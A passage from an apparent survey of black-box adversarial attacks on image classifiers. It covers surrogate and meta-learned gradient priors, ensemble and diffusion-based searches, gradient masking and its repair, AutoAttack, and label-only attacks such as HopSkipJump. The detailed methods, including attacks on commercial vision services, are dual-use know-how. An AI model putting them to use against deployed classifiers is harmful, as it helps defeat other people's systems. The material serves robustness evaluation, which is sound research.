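The surrogate reduced the number of queries by 61% on ResNet-50, a smaller network from the surrogate's family, and by 43% on Inception v3, which has a different design. Tiles helped even when the attacker already had a surrogate, so the two kinds of knowledge overlap only partly. On Inception v3, the attack took 745 queries with the calculated weight $\lambda$ and 1,119 with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5 throughout.

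A fixed weight does badly partly because the surrogate becomes less useful as the attack goes on. Cheng and colleagues found that the similarity between the two exact gradients falls from step to step, and the calculated weight falls with it. This is probably because the early steps use up the weaknesses the two models share.

The surrogate's benefit varied widely against models that alter each image before classifying it. Against a defence that transforms the input at random, the surrogate raised the attack's success rate from 19.5% to 60.4%. Random changes to the input make finite differences unreliable but don't affect the surrogate's gradient. Against a defence that removes noise with a trained network, the success rate barely changed, from 50.3% to 51.4%. The denoising network may change which patterns affect the target, which would make the gradient of a surrogate without one less useful.

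### Training a model to predict the gradient

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained a separate neural network to predict the gradient from the image. For training data, they computed the exact gradients of several classifiers they owned on 10,000 images per dataset.

The target's gradients will differ from those of the training classifiers, so the network has to adapt during the attack. Du and colleagues prepared it with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks from a few examples. They repeatedly trained copies of the network briefly on each classifier's gradients, then moved the shared starting parameters towards the average of the trained copies' parameters. The network then needed only a little more training to fit any of the classifiers.

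During the attack, most steps take their direction from the network's prediction, which requires no queries. Every third or fifth step, depending on the dataset, the attacker measures some of the derivatives on the target and trains the network further on the results. On colour images, each round of measurement covers 500 input values and takes 1,000 queries. The attacker picks the values with the largest entries in the previous gradient map. This is similar to the version of the sign experiment in which the largest derivatives got the correct signs.

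Du and colleagues also compared the estimates with the target's exact gradients, which few papers on black-box attacks do. They attacked a ResNet-34 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, and used ZOO as the comparison method. The query counts are averages per attack, not per gradient estimate.

| Goal | Method | Cosine similarity | Queries per attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
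| Untargeted | ZOO | 0.395 | 25,344 | 100% |
| Untargeted | Meta-attack | 0.356 | 3,268 | 99% |
| Targeted | ZOO | 0.363 | 88,966 | 60% |
| Targeted | Meta-attack | 0.225 | 12,897 | 54% |

In untargeted attacks, the predicted gradient was nearly as accurate as ZOO's and took 87% fewer queries. Neither was close to the exact gradient, since a cosine similarity of 0.36 corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. Both attacks still fooled the model almost every time. The prediction was clearly less accurate in targeted attacks.

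Training on several classifiers seems to be essential. In untargeted attacks on an MNIST model, the full method needed 1,103 queries, while a network trained on the gradients of just one classifier needed 1,899. A network with random starting parameters needed 1,721, but it failed on 8.8% of the images. A network trained on one classifier probably learns that classifier's peculiarities, and the attacker then needs queries to correct them.

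Results for the meta-attack have varied widely between tests. Du and colleagues found that the bandit attack succeeded on only 73% of images for the ResNet-34, with nearly 10,000 queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in untargeted attacks on another Tiny ImageNet model, the bandit attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with 964 queries and the meta-attack on 71.1% with 3,789. The two tests used different budgets and target models, and each method has several settings to tune, so neither comparison settles which attack is better.

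### Searching over a set of surrogates

Cai and colleagues gave their surrogates a larger role. Their attack builds complete adversarial examples from the exact gradients of up to 20 surrogates, without estimating the target's input gradient, and uses queries only to set each surrogate's weight.

The attacker runs PGD on a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, starting with equal weights, and sends the resulting image to the target. If the attack fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. The attacker runs PGD with each set, queries the target with both images, keeps the set that worked better, and moves on to another surrogate. The search has only 20 dimensions, one for each surrogate, instead of the hundreds of thousands in an image.

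Finite differences lose very little accuracy in such a small space. Cai and colleagues compared their search with a white-box version that used the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, and the two performed about equally well on 100 images.

Targeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers succeeded on 95.9% to 99.7% of 1,000 images and averaged 1.8 to 3.0 queries. Untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 99.8% and averaged 1.2 queries. Both used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

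Most of the untargeted attacks succeeded without any search, because the first image, made with equal weights, already fooled the targets more than 94% of the time. The search matters more for targeted attacks. On VGG-19, the first query succeeded on 54% of images, and up to 50 queries raised this to 96%. On DenseNet-121, the first image failed on 24.5% of the test set. Cai and colleagues switched to a strong pixel-based random search for those images, but it succeeded on only a third of them within 500 queries.

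The attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, whose model and list of labels the attackers didn't know. With a budget of 12, it changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, using 2.9 queries on average. Any change counted as a success. Some of the service's labels are much more general than others, so some of the new labels may have been reasonable descriptions of the same picture.

Keeping the query count low requires more computation by the attacker. Generating one query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on the graphics card used in the experiments. The attacker also needs 20 good models for the target's task. These are unusually easy to get for ImageNet, because dozens of trained classifiers are free to download. The targets in the main experiments came from the same software library as the surrogates and had the same training data and classes.

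The attack is weaker when the target differs more from the surrogates. Cai and colleagues stored the series of images that their method produced while attacking VGG-19 and tried them in order on six other models, looking only at the predicted class. This fooled five of the models on nearly every image. The sixth, ViT-L-16, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its structure is very different from that of most of the 20 surrogates, only one of which was a vision transformer. On ViT-L-16, the first stored image succeeded in 18% of cases, and trying the rest raised this to 63%.

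The ensemble search can change how much weight each surrogate gets, but it builds every image from the surrogates' gradients. If none of the surrogates resembles the target, no choice of weights will help much. An attacker who estimates the target's gradient directly doesn't face this problem, and P-RGF reduces it by measuring how much to rely on the surrogate.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

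Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, took their prior knowledge from an image generator instead of surrogates. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Many diffusion models, including the Stable Diffusion model used in this attack, work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and decode it into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion's latent has 48 times fewer values than the picture. By the square-root law, the same number of random directions should therefore give a cosine similarity about seven times as high, measured against the gradient with respect to the latent.

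The attacker runs the denoising process backwards for five steps, turning the photograph into a slightly noisy latent from which the model can rebuild it. The model then removes the noise in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attacker runs a score-based attack on the latent, decoding every probe into a picture and sending it to the target. Each of these six points allows 120 queries, so the attack uses at most 720. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining denoising steps blend each change into natural-looking content.

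They adapted six existing attacks in this way and tried them on 11 ImageNet classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 89.4% on the unaltered images. The best version, which takes signed steps based on one-sided differences along random directions, reduced the average accuracy to 12.1%. NES reduced it to 12.6% and the bandit attack to 16.7%. The bandit attack's memory of earlier steps may help less here because the latent changes with every denoising step. An attack that changes one value of the latent at a time reduced accuracy only to 70.8%.

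The strongest attack that used only a surrogate left 17.7%, and its images were less natural as measured by FID, which is lower when the statistics of a set of images are closer to those of real photographs. Its FID was 72.0, compared with 59.6 for the best latent attack. But the surrogate results are averages over attacks that used one surrogate at a time, and Cai and colleagues showed how much stronger a set of 20 can be, so the comparison doesn't show that 720 queries help more than a good collection of surrogates.

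The latent attack also has no fixed pixel budget. It limits how far each call can move the latent, but even a small latent change can alter many pixels by a large amount, so its success rates cannot be compared with those of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks above.

Besides narrowing the search space, the diffusion model can supply information about what each class looks like. In one variant, the attacker uses one extra query per step to find the target model's second most probable class and steers the denoising towards it. This cut average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4 because features of the other class began to appear in the picture. Steering without the score-based attack achieved very little, leaving ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy in a separate test at a weaker setting.

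Chen and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained classifiers, since such training can make a target respond differently from an ordinary surrogate. Without steering, the best latent attack reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%, compared with 16.5% for the strongest surrogate attack.

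## When the exact gradient misleads, from 2018

In 2018, two groups of researchers showed that on some models, particularly ones built to resist attacks, an attacker does better by measuring how the output responds to sizeable changes to the input than by following the exact gradient. The methods described so far treat the exact gradient as the ideal that an estimate should approach.

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input, but an attack makes a finite one. Take a function that rounds its input to one decimal place:

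$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}(10x)}{10}.$$

Its graph is a staircase. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. But raising $x$ from 0.52 to 0.82 raises $f$ from 0.5 to 0.8, so the finite difference is 1, which is the overall slope of the staircase. The probe has to be large compared with the stairs, because going from 0.52 to 0.53 gives a slope of 0, and going from 0.54 to 0.56 gives a slope of 5.

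If the four-input classifier rounded its inputs this way, its exact gradient at the starting point would be zero for every input. FGSM would leave the inputs unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. The score-based attacker probing with $h = 0.1$ would get the same finite differences as before, take the same step of 0.3 and flip the decision.

The exact gradient of a smooth function can mislead too. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ rises steadily apart from a tiny ripple, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. A finite difference with $h = 0.3$ stays within 0.07 of 1, the slope without the ripple.

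### How gradients fail, and whether queries help

Gradient masking means that a model's exact gradient is useless to an attacker even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the model contains a step like the rounding above, and sometimes because of numerical instability. Querying the model helps if the probes are large enough to cross the jumps.

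Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices on each run, so one gradient reflects only one set of choices. Queries are much less useful here. If the random choices shift each score by about 0.01, a central difference with $h = 0.01$ has a typical error of about 0.7, because the attacker divides the noise by a small number. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) name randomised models as the most common kind of model that defeats gradient-free attacks.

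Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as when a defence runs a network many times to clean an image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change at each step, and the product can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. An attacker who only compares outputs avoids this problem, though each query takes a lot of computation.

An ordinary classifier can also lose its gradient by being too confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this happens with the usual logarithmic loss. A network computes its probabilities $p_i$ from internal scores $z_i$, called logits, and the gradient of the loss is

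$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, the factor multiplying each logit's gradient is close to zero, and computer arithmetic can round the whole expression to zero. The logits may still depend strongly on the input.

This kind of saturation can also leave a score-based attacker without a signal. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17, so every nearby probe returns the same number. If the model also returns the other classes' tiny probabilities at full precision, the attacker can still use the gap in log probabilities, which changes between probes. Otherwise, the attacker needs a method that uses only labels.

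### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

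Athalye and colleagues did this mostly by repairing the gradient rather than estimating it from queries. For shattered gradients, they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forward, but during backpropagation replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences barely change the image when they clean it, so the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged. In the rounding example, this replaces the derivative of 0 with 1, the staircase's overall slope.

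For randomised models, the attacker averages the gradients from several runs. This works because the gradient of an average output is the average of the gradients. The table shows six of the seven defences. (The seventh paper proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples.)

| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Repair | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into strings of 0s and 1s | BPDA | 0% |
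| Image transformations | Some are random or have no derivative | BPDA, averaging | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Averaging | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Alters each image at random | Averaging | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image in a long loop | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Rebuilds the image in a long loop | BPDA | 55% |

Thermometer encoding is a defence that appeared stronger than it was. With ten levels, it represents a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000. The original paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR10 against its own white-box attack. But adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, so attackers without access to the model did better than attackers with it. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%. A network trained adversarially without the encoding kept 47%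 accuracy, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed random resizing and padding as a defense, and dismissed a stronger attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients over random patterns was enough to reduce the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

### Querying the defended model

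Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They ran a gradient attack through the whole defended model where the gradient was available, and used SPSA, the random-direction estimator, where it was unavailable or useless. They limited perturbations to 8 for CIFAR10 and 2 for ImageNet on the 0-to-255 scale.

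| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier kind of test | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Denoising network, ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole model |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradients over random choices |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

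Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% using a corrected gradient, and Uesato and colleagues reduced it to 10% without using the gradient. Their implementations differed, but the similar results suggest that both attacks found the same underlying weakness.

Attacks from a surrogate can also make a defense look stronger than it is, as happened with the denoising network. Adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier hardly affected the defended one, which kept 75% accuracy, but PGD on the complete model reduced its accuracy to 0%. The denoiser has a usable gradient, but the earlier evaluation did not use it.

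Uesato and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a comparison because they did not expect adversarial training to hide the gradient. If the network's loss had many small ripples, SPSA's finite probes should have found adversarial examples that PGD missed. They did so on only 0.2% of images, and SPSA was the weaker attack overall, so the exact gradient seems to have been more useful for attacking this network.

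SPSA could need more than 800,000 queries for one image, because the main experiments averaged 8,192 measurements per step for up to 100 steps, although many attacks finished within ten. PixelDefend was so slow that Uesato and colleagues tested it on only 100 images. In a trial on an undefended ImageNet classifier with 2,048 measurements per step, SPSA and NES each reduced accuracy to 2%, while a version of ZOO without its ImageNet techniques reduced it to 43%.

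### What it means when a black-box attack wins

Both groups' findings led to the diagnostic rule that if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same model, something is wrong with the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues reason that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including sending queries. Full access is therefore never a disadvantage in principle, but a white-box attacker can still lose by relying only on a faulty gradient.

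A white-box attacker also has better options than queries, such as replacing the component that makes the gradient unreliable, averaging over random choices, or using a different loss. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because its directions are slightly wrong, but each step still takes only one forward and one backward pass. Uesato and colleagues estimate that gradient-free methods are orders of magnitude less efficient.

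Carlini and colleagues recommend applying the rule to individual images as well as to averages. If PGD succeeds on half the images and SPSA succeeds on the other half, their averages are equal, but PGD has failed on every image where SPSA succeeded. They also recommend trying a label-only attack, since a defence that hides or thresholds its scores can stop score-based attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

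A black-box attack that loses to a gradient attack doesn't prove that the gradient is sound, because the black-box attack may have had too few queries, poor settings or a randomised target. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a misleading gradient. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, random noise may fool the model where gradient attacks fail, or a larger distortion budget may not make attacks more successful. An attack that still fails with an unlimited budget is also a sign, because the attacker could then replace the image entirely.

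### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built this check into AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and a third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth is Square Attack, a score-based random search that changes square patches of the image, using up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

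One version of PGD uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a new loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, DLR divides the gap between the two highest logits by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 would saturate the probabilities but leave this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from published papers on defences. Under attack, 48 were less accurate than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. The table shows the accuracy of five models under individual attacks, including a randomised model tested separately. Mądry's group trained two of the five, and the groups of Pang, Xiao and Wang proposed the others.

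| Model | No attack | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| Pang, CIFAR10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| Xiao, CIFAR10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% |
| Wang, CIFAR10, randomised | 82.39% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 78.61% |

On Pang's model, Square Attack easily beat PGD with the ordinary loss, so the diagnostic rule would have revealed the problem. With a different loss, the exact gradient was far more effective than the queries. On Xiao's model, Square Attack beat both versions of PGD, and FAB did not fool the model on any image. Only Square Attack came close to the combined result of 18.50%, which is a good argument for including a query-based attack.

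Wang's model has the opposite weakness. Attacking it with averaged gradients cut its accuracy to below 50%. But Square Attack barely affected it, even though Croce and Hein averaged 20 runs of the model for each proposed change.

A black-box attack can beat white-box attacks even when the model has no serious gradient masking problem. On Mądry's MNIST network, Square Attack beat AutoAttack's versions of PGD by about two percentage points. But *Square Attack* (2019) reports that the attack left 88.25% accuracy with 50 restarts, slightly worse than the best white-box attack known at the time, which left 88.13%. The white-box attacks in AutoAttack had probably stopped too early.

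The same MNIST network behaves very differently under an $\ell_2$ budget, which it was not trained to resist. With a budget of 2.5, one run of PGD left 69.2% accuracy and 100 restarts left 36.0%, while Square Attack left 2.4%. Among other score-based attacks, the bandit attack left 32.4% and SignHunter left 94.9%, so testing with just one black-box attack could miss severe masking.

### Checks in 2025 and 2026

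Recent evaluations still find masked gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used gradients computed through it but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. Another, CRDR, held up well, and PGD with the true gradient was the best attack on it or a close second. But at a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, BPDA sometimes beat the true gradient on CRDR too. A gradient that is reliable for small changes can therefore become less reliable for large ones.

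Saturation also remains a problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that classifiers for marked ballots often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1, so backpropagation returned zero gradients. The paper fixed this by modifying the DLR loss, because the original needs a third-highest logit, which a two-class model doesn't have.

Some other papers conclude too much from a black-box attack's failure. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD on small greyscale images, mostly using kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. SPSA was weaker on nearly every model, and the paper takes this as confirmation that those models do not mask their gradients. But most of the tests used only 16 samples per gradient estimate. For an image with 784 values, the square-root law gives a cosine similarity of about 0.14,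 so SPSA could easily have been weaker on a masked model too. The result for Laplace RFC, the one model where SPSA was not weaker, is more convincing because even this weak attack exposed a problem.

A malware detector described in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) raises the same difficulty. Square Attack, limited to 5,000 queries, succeeded on 24.3% of samples, and a label-only attack, limited to 3,000, succeeded on 18.7%. The paper concludes that the robustness is genuine, but query limits that were too low could also explain these results.

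*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the rule more cautiously. It reports that Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack's three white-box attacks, as expected. It treats this as one of several checks, including whether attacks improve with more steps.

*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, relies on transfer instead. White-box attacks had a strong effect and adversarial examples from other models had almost none, which the paper takes as evidence against gradient masking. The strong white-box results show that the gradient was informative, but the failed transfer is weaker evidence because the denoising network also resisted transferred examples. The paper leaves query-based attacks to future work.

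### FGSM and the batch-normalised networks

Masking may also explain why FGSM failed in the comparison by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, where it left the error rates of all four batch-normalised VGG networks unchanged. The diagnostic rule doesn't strictly apply, because the greedy local search that beat FGSM could change a few pixel values by much more than FGSM could. But adversarial images probably existed within FGSM's perturbation limit, since FGSM often worked on a different batch-normalised network for CIFAR10.

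The best clue is the unchanged error rate, which suggests that the gradient was exactly zero and FGSM returned the original images. If the gradient had only pointed in poor directions, FGSM would still have moved the pixels by the full budget of 0.2, which would almost certainly have changed a few borderline predictions.

Saturation could cause this only if it affected every correctly classified image, including those on which the network was unsure. Even then, FGSM also used the losses for the wrong labels. When the network is certain of the true class $y$, the loss for a wrong label $j$ has a gradient of about $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j$, which does not vanish. Stepping against this gradient should have fooled the network at least occasionally.

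An error in computing the gradient would fit better. In normal use, batch normalisation only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, which doesn't harm the gradient. During training, it subtracts the average over the current batch of images. If the software stays in training mode and processes one image at a time, each value in a fully connected layer equals its own average, so the layer produces the same output for every image and the gradient is zero for every label. Some versions of VGG normalise a fully connected layer, while Network-in-Network has no fully connected layers, which would explain why FGSM failed completely only on VGG.

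This explanation is an inference from the published error rates. If it is correct, the experiment computed the wrong gradient, and the network did not mask the right one. Recomputing the gradients in normal mode and counting the zeros would test this. Running SPSA within the same budget of 0.2 would show whether FGSM had missed adversarial images.

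## Attacks that see only the predicted label, from 2018

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can't measure slopes in the usual way, because small probes almost never change the label, as in the four-input example. Larger probes worked on the staircase function in the previous section, but here the function has only one step, which may be far from the input. That step is the decision boundary, the surface that separates the inputs the model assigns to the true class from all the others.

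Label-only attacks usually start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however little it resembles the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. Such an attack has an adversarial example from the start, so researchers mostly report how far that example is from the original after a given number of queries.

### Boundary Attack

Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge introduced Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from random noise, or from a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted, and repeats two moves:

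1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and query the result.
2. If the image is still misclassified, move it slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if it is still misclassified.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much for steps of that length, so the attack shortens them. The inward steps also shrink as the image gets closer to the original, and the attack ends when they are almost zero.

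The random walk's median change was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack on four of five networks, but DeepFool, another white-box attack, found smaller changes than the random walk on all three ImageNet networks. The random walk also needed many more queries, averaging 1.2 million per image on ResNet-50, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack and fewer than 50 passes in total for DeepFool. The change becomes hard to see after far fewer queries, so an attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can stop much earlier.

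### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a quantity that usually changes smoothly even though the label doesn't. Starting at the original image $x_0$, travel in a direction $\theta$ until the label changes, and record the distance:

$$D(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \ne y\Big\}.$$

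Here $f$ returns the predicted class and $y$ is the true class. A small change in the direction $\theta$ usually changes the distance $D$ only slightly, so the attacker can estimate how $D$ varies with $\theta$ using finite differences along random directions, then adjust $\theta$ to reduce $D$.

Each value of $D$ requires a search. The attacker lengthens or shortens the last known distance by 1% at a time until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Each search takes tens of queries, and Cheng and colleagues averaged over 20 random directions for each step.

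On ImageNet, the optimisation attack reached an average $\ell_2$ distance of 4.71 with about 127,000 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 5.98 with about 123,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR10, the optimisation attack did no better than Boundary Attack. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 1.94 on the same ImageNet network. Cheng and colleagues had tuned that attack's constant $c$ for each image, and they argue that Boundary Attack looked as good as the white-box attack in the earlier comparison because a single value of $c$ was used there.

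A year later, several of the same researchers removed most of the searches. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the attacker doesn't need to know the exact distance in each new direction, only whether it is shorter than the current one. The attacker can find this out with one query, by going the current distance in the new direction and checking whether the label has changed.

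In the four-input classifier, lowering $a$ alone reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.5. To test a direction that lowers $a$ and raises $b$ equally, the attacker goes 0.5 that way, to $a = 0.146$ and $b = 0.854$. There $z = -0.06$, so the label is wrong and the new direction must be shorter. (Its actual length is 0.471, but finding that number would take a search.)

Sign-OPT adds up the random directions, counting those that lengthen the distance as positive and those that shorten it as negative, and moves $\theta$ against the total. Cheng and colleagues report that this takes 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. They also tried using a support vector machine to find a direction consistent with all the yes-or-no answers, and it performed about equally well. This is expected, because the two methods give almost the same result when the random directions are nearly perpendicular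 and equal in length.

Their convergence proof is much weaker than their experimental results. It bounds the remaining slope of $D$ by a sum of two terms, one of which is proportional to $d/\sqrt{Q}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $Q$ is the number of directions used per step. More steps don't reduce this term, so the attacker would need $Q$ proportional to $d^2$ to make it small, which means billions of directions per step for a photograph.

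### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimated a direction at the boundary. For an untargeted attack, let $S(x)$ be the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class, so the boundary is where $S(x) = 0$. The attacker can't see $S(x)$ but can tell its sign, $\phi(x)$, from the predicted label. The sign is $+1$ for a misclassified image and $-1$ otherwise.

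Each round under an $\ell_2$ budget has four stages:

1. Find the boundary. Take the point halfway between the misclassified image and the original, query it, and keep the half of the line on which the label changes. Repeat until the interval is very short, and keep the misclassified end as the current image $x$.
2. Send probes. Draw $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and query $x + \delta u_b$ for each.
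3. Average the answers:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

4. Step along $\hat v$, away from the boundary and into the misclassified region. The first step length to try is the distance to the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. If the result is no longer misclassified, halve the step until it is.

The next round starts with another binary search towards the original image. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker steps along the signs of $\hat v$ and returns towards the original by clipping pixel values instead of following a straight line.

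The average lies along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. Each probe has a part along the normal and a part along the surface. If the boundary is flat, only the part along the normal affects the answer. The formula keeps probes that land in the misclassified region and reverses the others, so every probe contributes a positive amount along the normal. The parts along the surface are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel on average.

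The normal is also the direction of the gradient of $S$. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss has the same direction. With more classes, the normal follows the gradient of a loss that compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class.

Lowering $a$ to 0 puts the four-input classifier exactly on its boundary. From there, the classifier returns the true class along both directions used in earlier sections, $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, 1)$, so the attacker reverses both and adds them to get $(-2, 0, 0, -2)$. This estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the true normal, compared with 0.77 for an attacker who sees scores and uses the same two directions. The attacker who sees only labels weights both directions equally, although the probability changes seven times as fast along the second as along the first.

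The binary search leaves $x$ slightly on the misclassified side of the boundary, so more than half of the probes tend to return $+1$. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the mean returned value from each value before multiplying it by $u_b$.

Round $t$ uses $100\sqrt{t}$ probes, so the first uses 100. For a 224-by-224 photograph, each binary search takes about 26 queries, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds and 20,000 for about 42.

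### How accurate a direction from labels can be

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, calculated how close this estimate comes to the true gradient of $S$. Suppose the probes are perpendicular to one another, the step $\delta$ is vanishingly small, and $a_b$ is the part of probe $b$ along the normal. Each answer is then the sign of $a_b$, and the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\hat v, \nabla S) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} \sum_{b=1}^{B} |a_b|.$$

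In $d$ dimensions, $a_b$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and its average absolute value is slightly smaller, $c/\sqrt{d}$. The expected similarity is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat v, \nabla S)\big] = c\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{d}}, \qquad \frac{2}{\pi} < c < 1.$$

This is the square-root law for scores, multiplied by a constant $c$. For anything as large as an image, $c$ is very close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80. At the boundary, an attacker who sees only labels therefore loses about a fifth of the accuracy, and can recover it by using 57% more probes. Each probe takes one query, whereas a central difference takes two, so labels give a slightly better direction than central differences for the same number of queries.

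Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack must then go to reaching the boundary and staying on it. Binary searches account for less of this extra, using about a fifth of the queries in the first round and 4% by the 42nd. More of it comes from the rounds needed to move the starting image, which may be very far from the original, closer to it.

The result assumes that the boundary is flat over the length of a probe, which is a strong condition in a high-dimensional space. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a random probe of length $\delta$ typically moves only $\delta/388$ along the normal. If the boundary curves by more than that over the same length, the answer depends on the curve instead of the direction. For finite steps, Li and colleagues prove only that the expected similarity is at least

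$$\left[2\left(1 - \Big(\frac{M\delta}{2\|\nabla S\|}\Big)^2\right)^{(d-1)/2} - 1\right] c\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{d}},$$

where $M$ limits how fast the gradient of $S$ can change. The bracket falls to zero once $M\delta/(2\|\nabla S\|)$ reaches about $1.2/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.003 for this image size. Beyond that, the theorem no longer guarantees that the estimate points even slightly the right way. It is a worst-case bound, though, because it assumes that every probe the curve could affect gives the wrong answer.

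Very small probes avoid the curvature, but $x$ then has to lie extremely close to the boundary, or nearly all the probes give the same answer. HopSkipJump sets $\delta$ to the remaining distance divided by $d$ and runs the binary search to a precision of $d^{-3/2}$ times the distance, which is about how far such a probe moves perpendicular to the boundary. Chen and colleagues compared the estimates with a CIFAR10 network's true gradient at five probe sizes, from a hundredth to a hundred times the recommended one. The recommended size gave the highest average similarity.

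Rounding is the other problem, as it was for ZOO. At a distance of 10, the formula for $\delta$ gives probes that change a typical pixel value in a 224-by-224 photograph by about 0.0000002, far too little to register in an ordinary image file. When Li and colleagues attacked two commercial face-analysis services, they rounded each probe before sending it and used the rounded change in the average. This makes the estimate match what the service received, but the probes still have to be large enough that rounding doesn't erase them.

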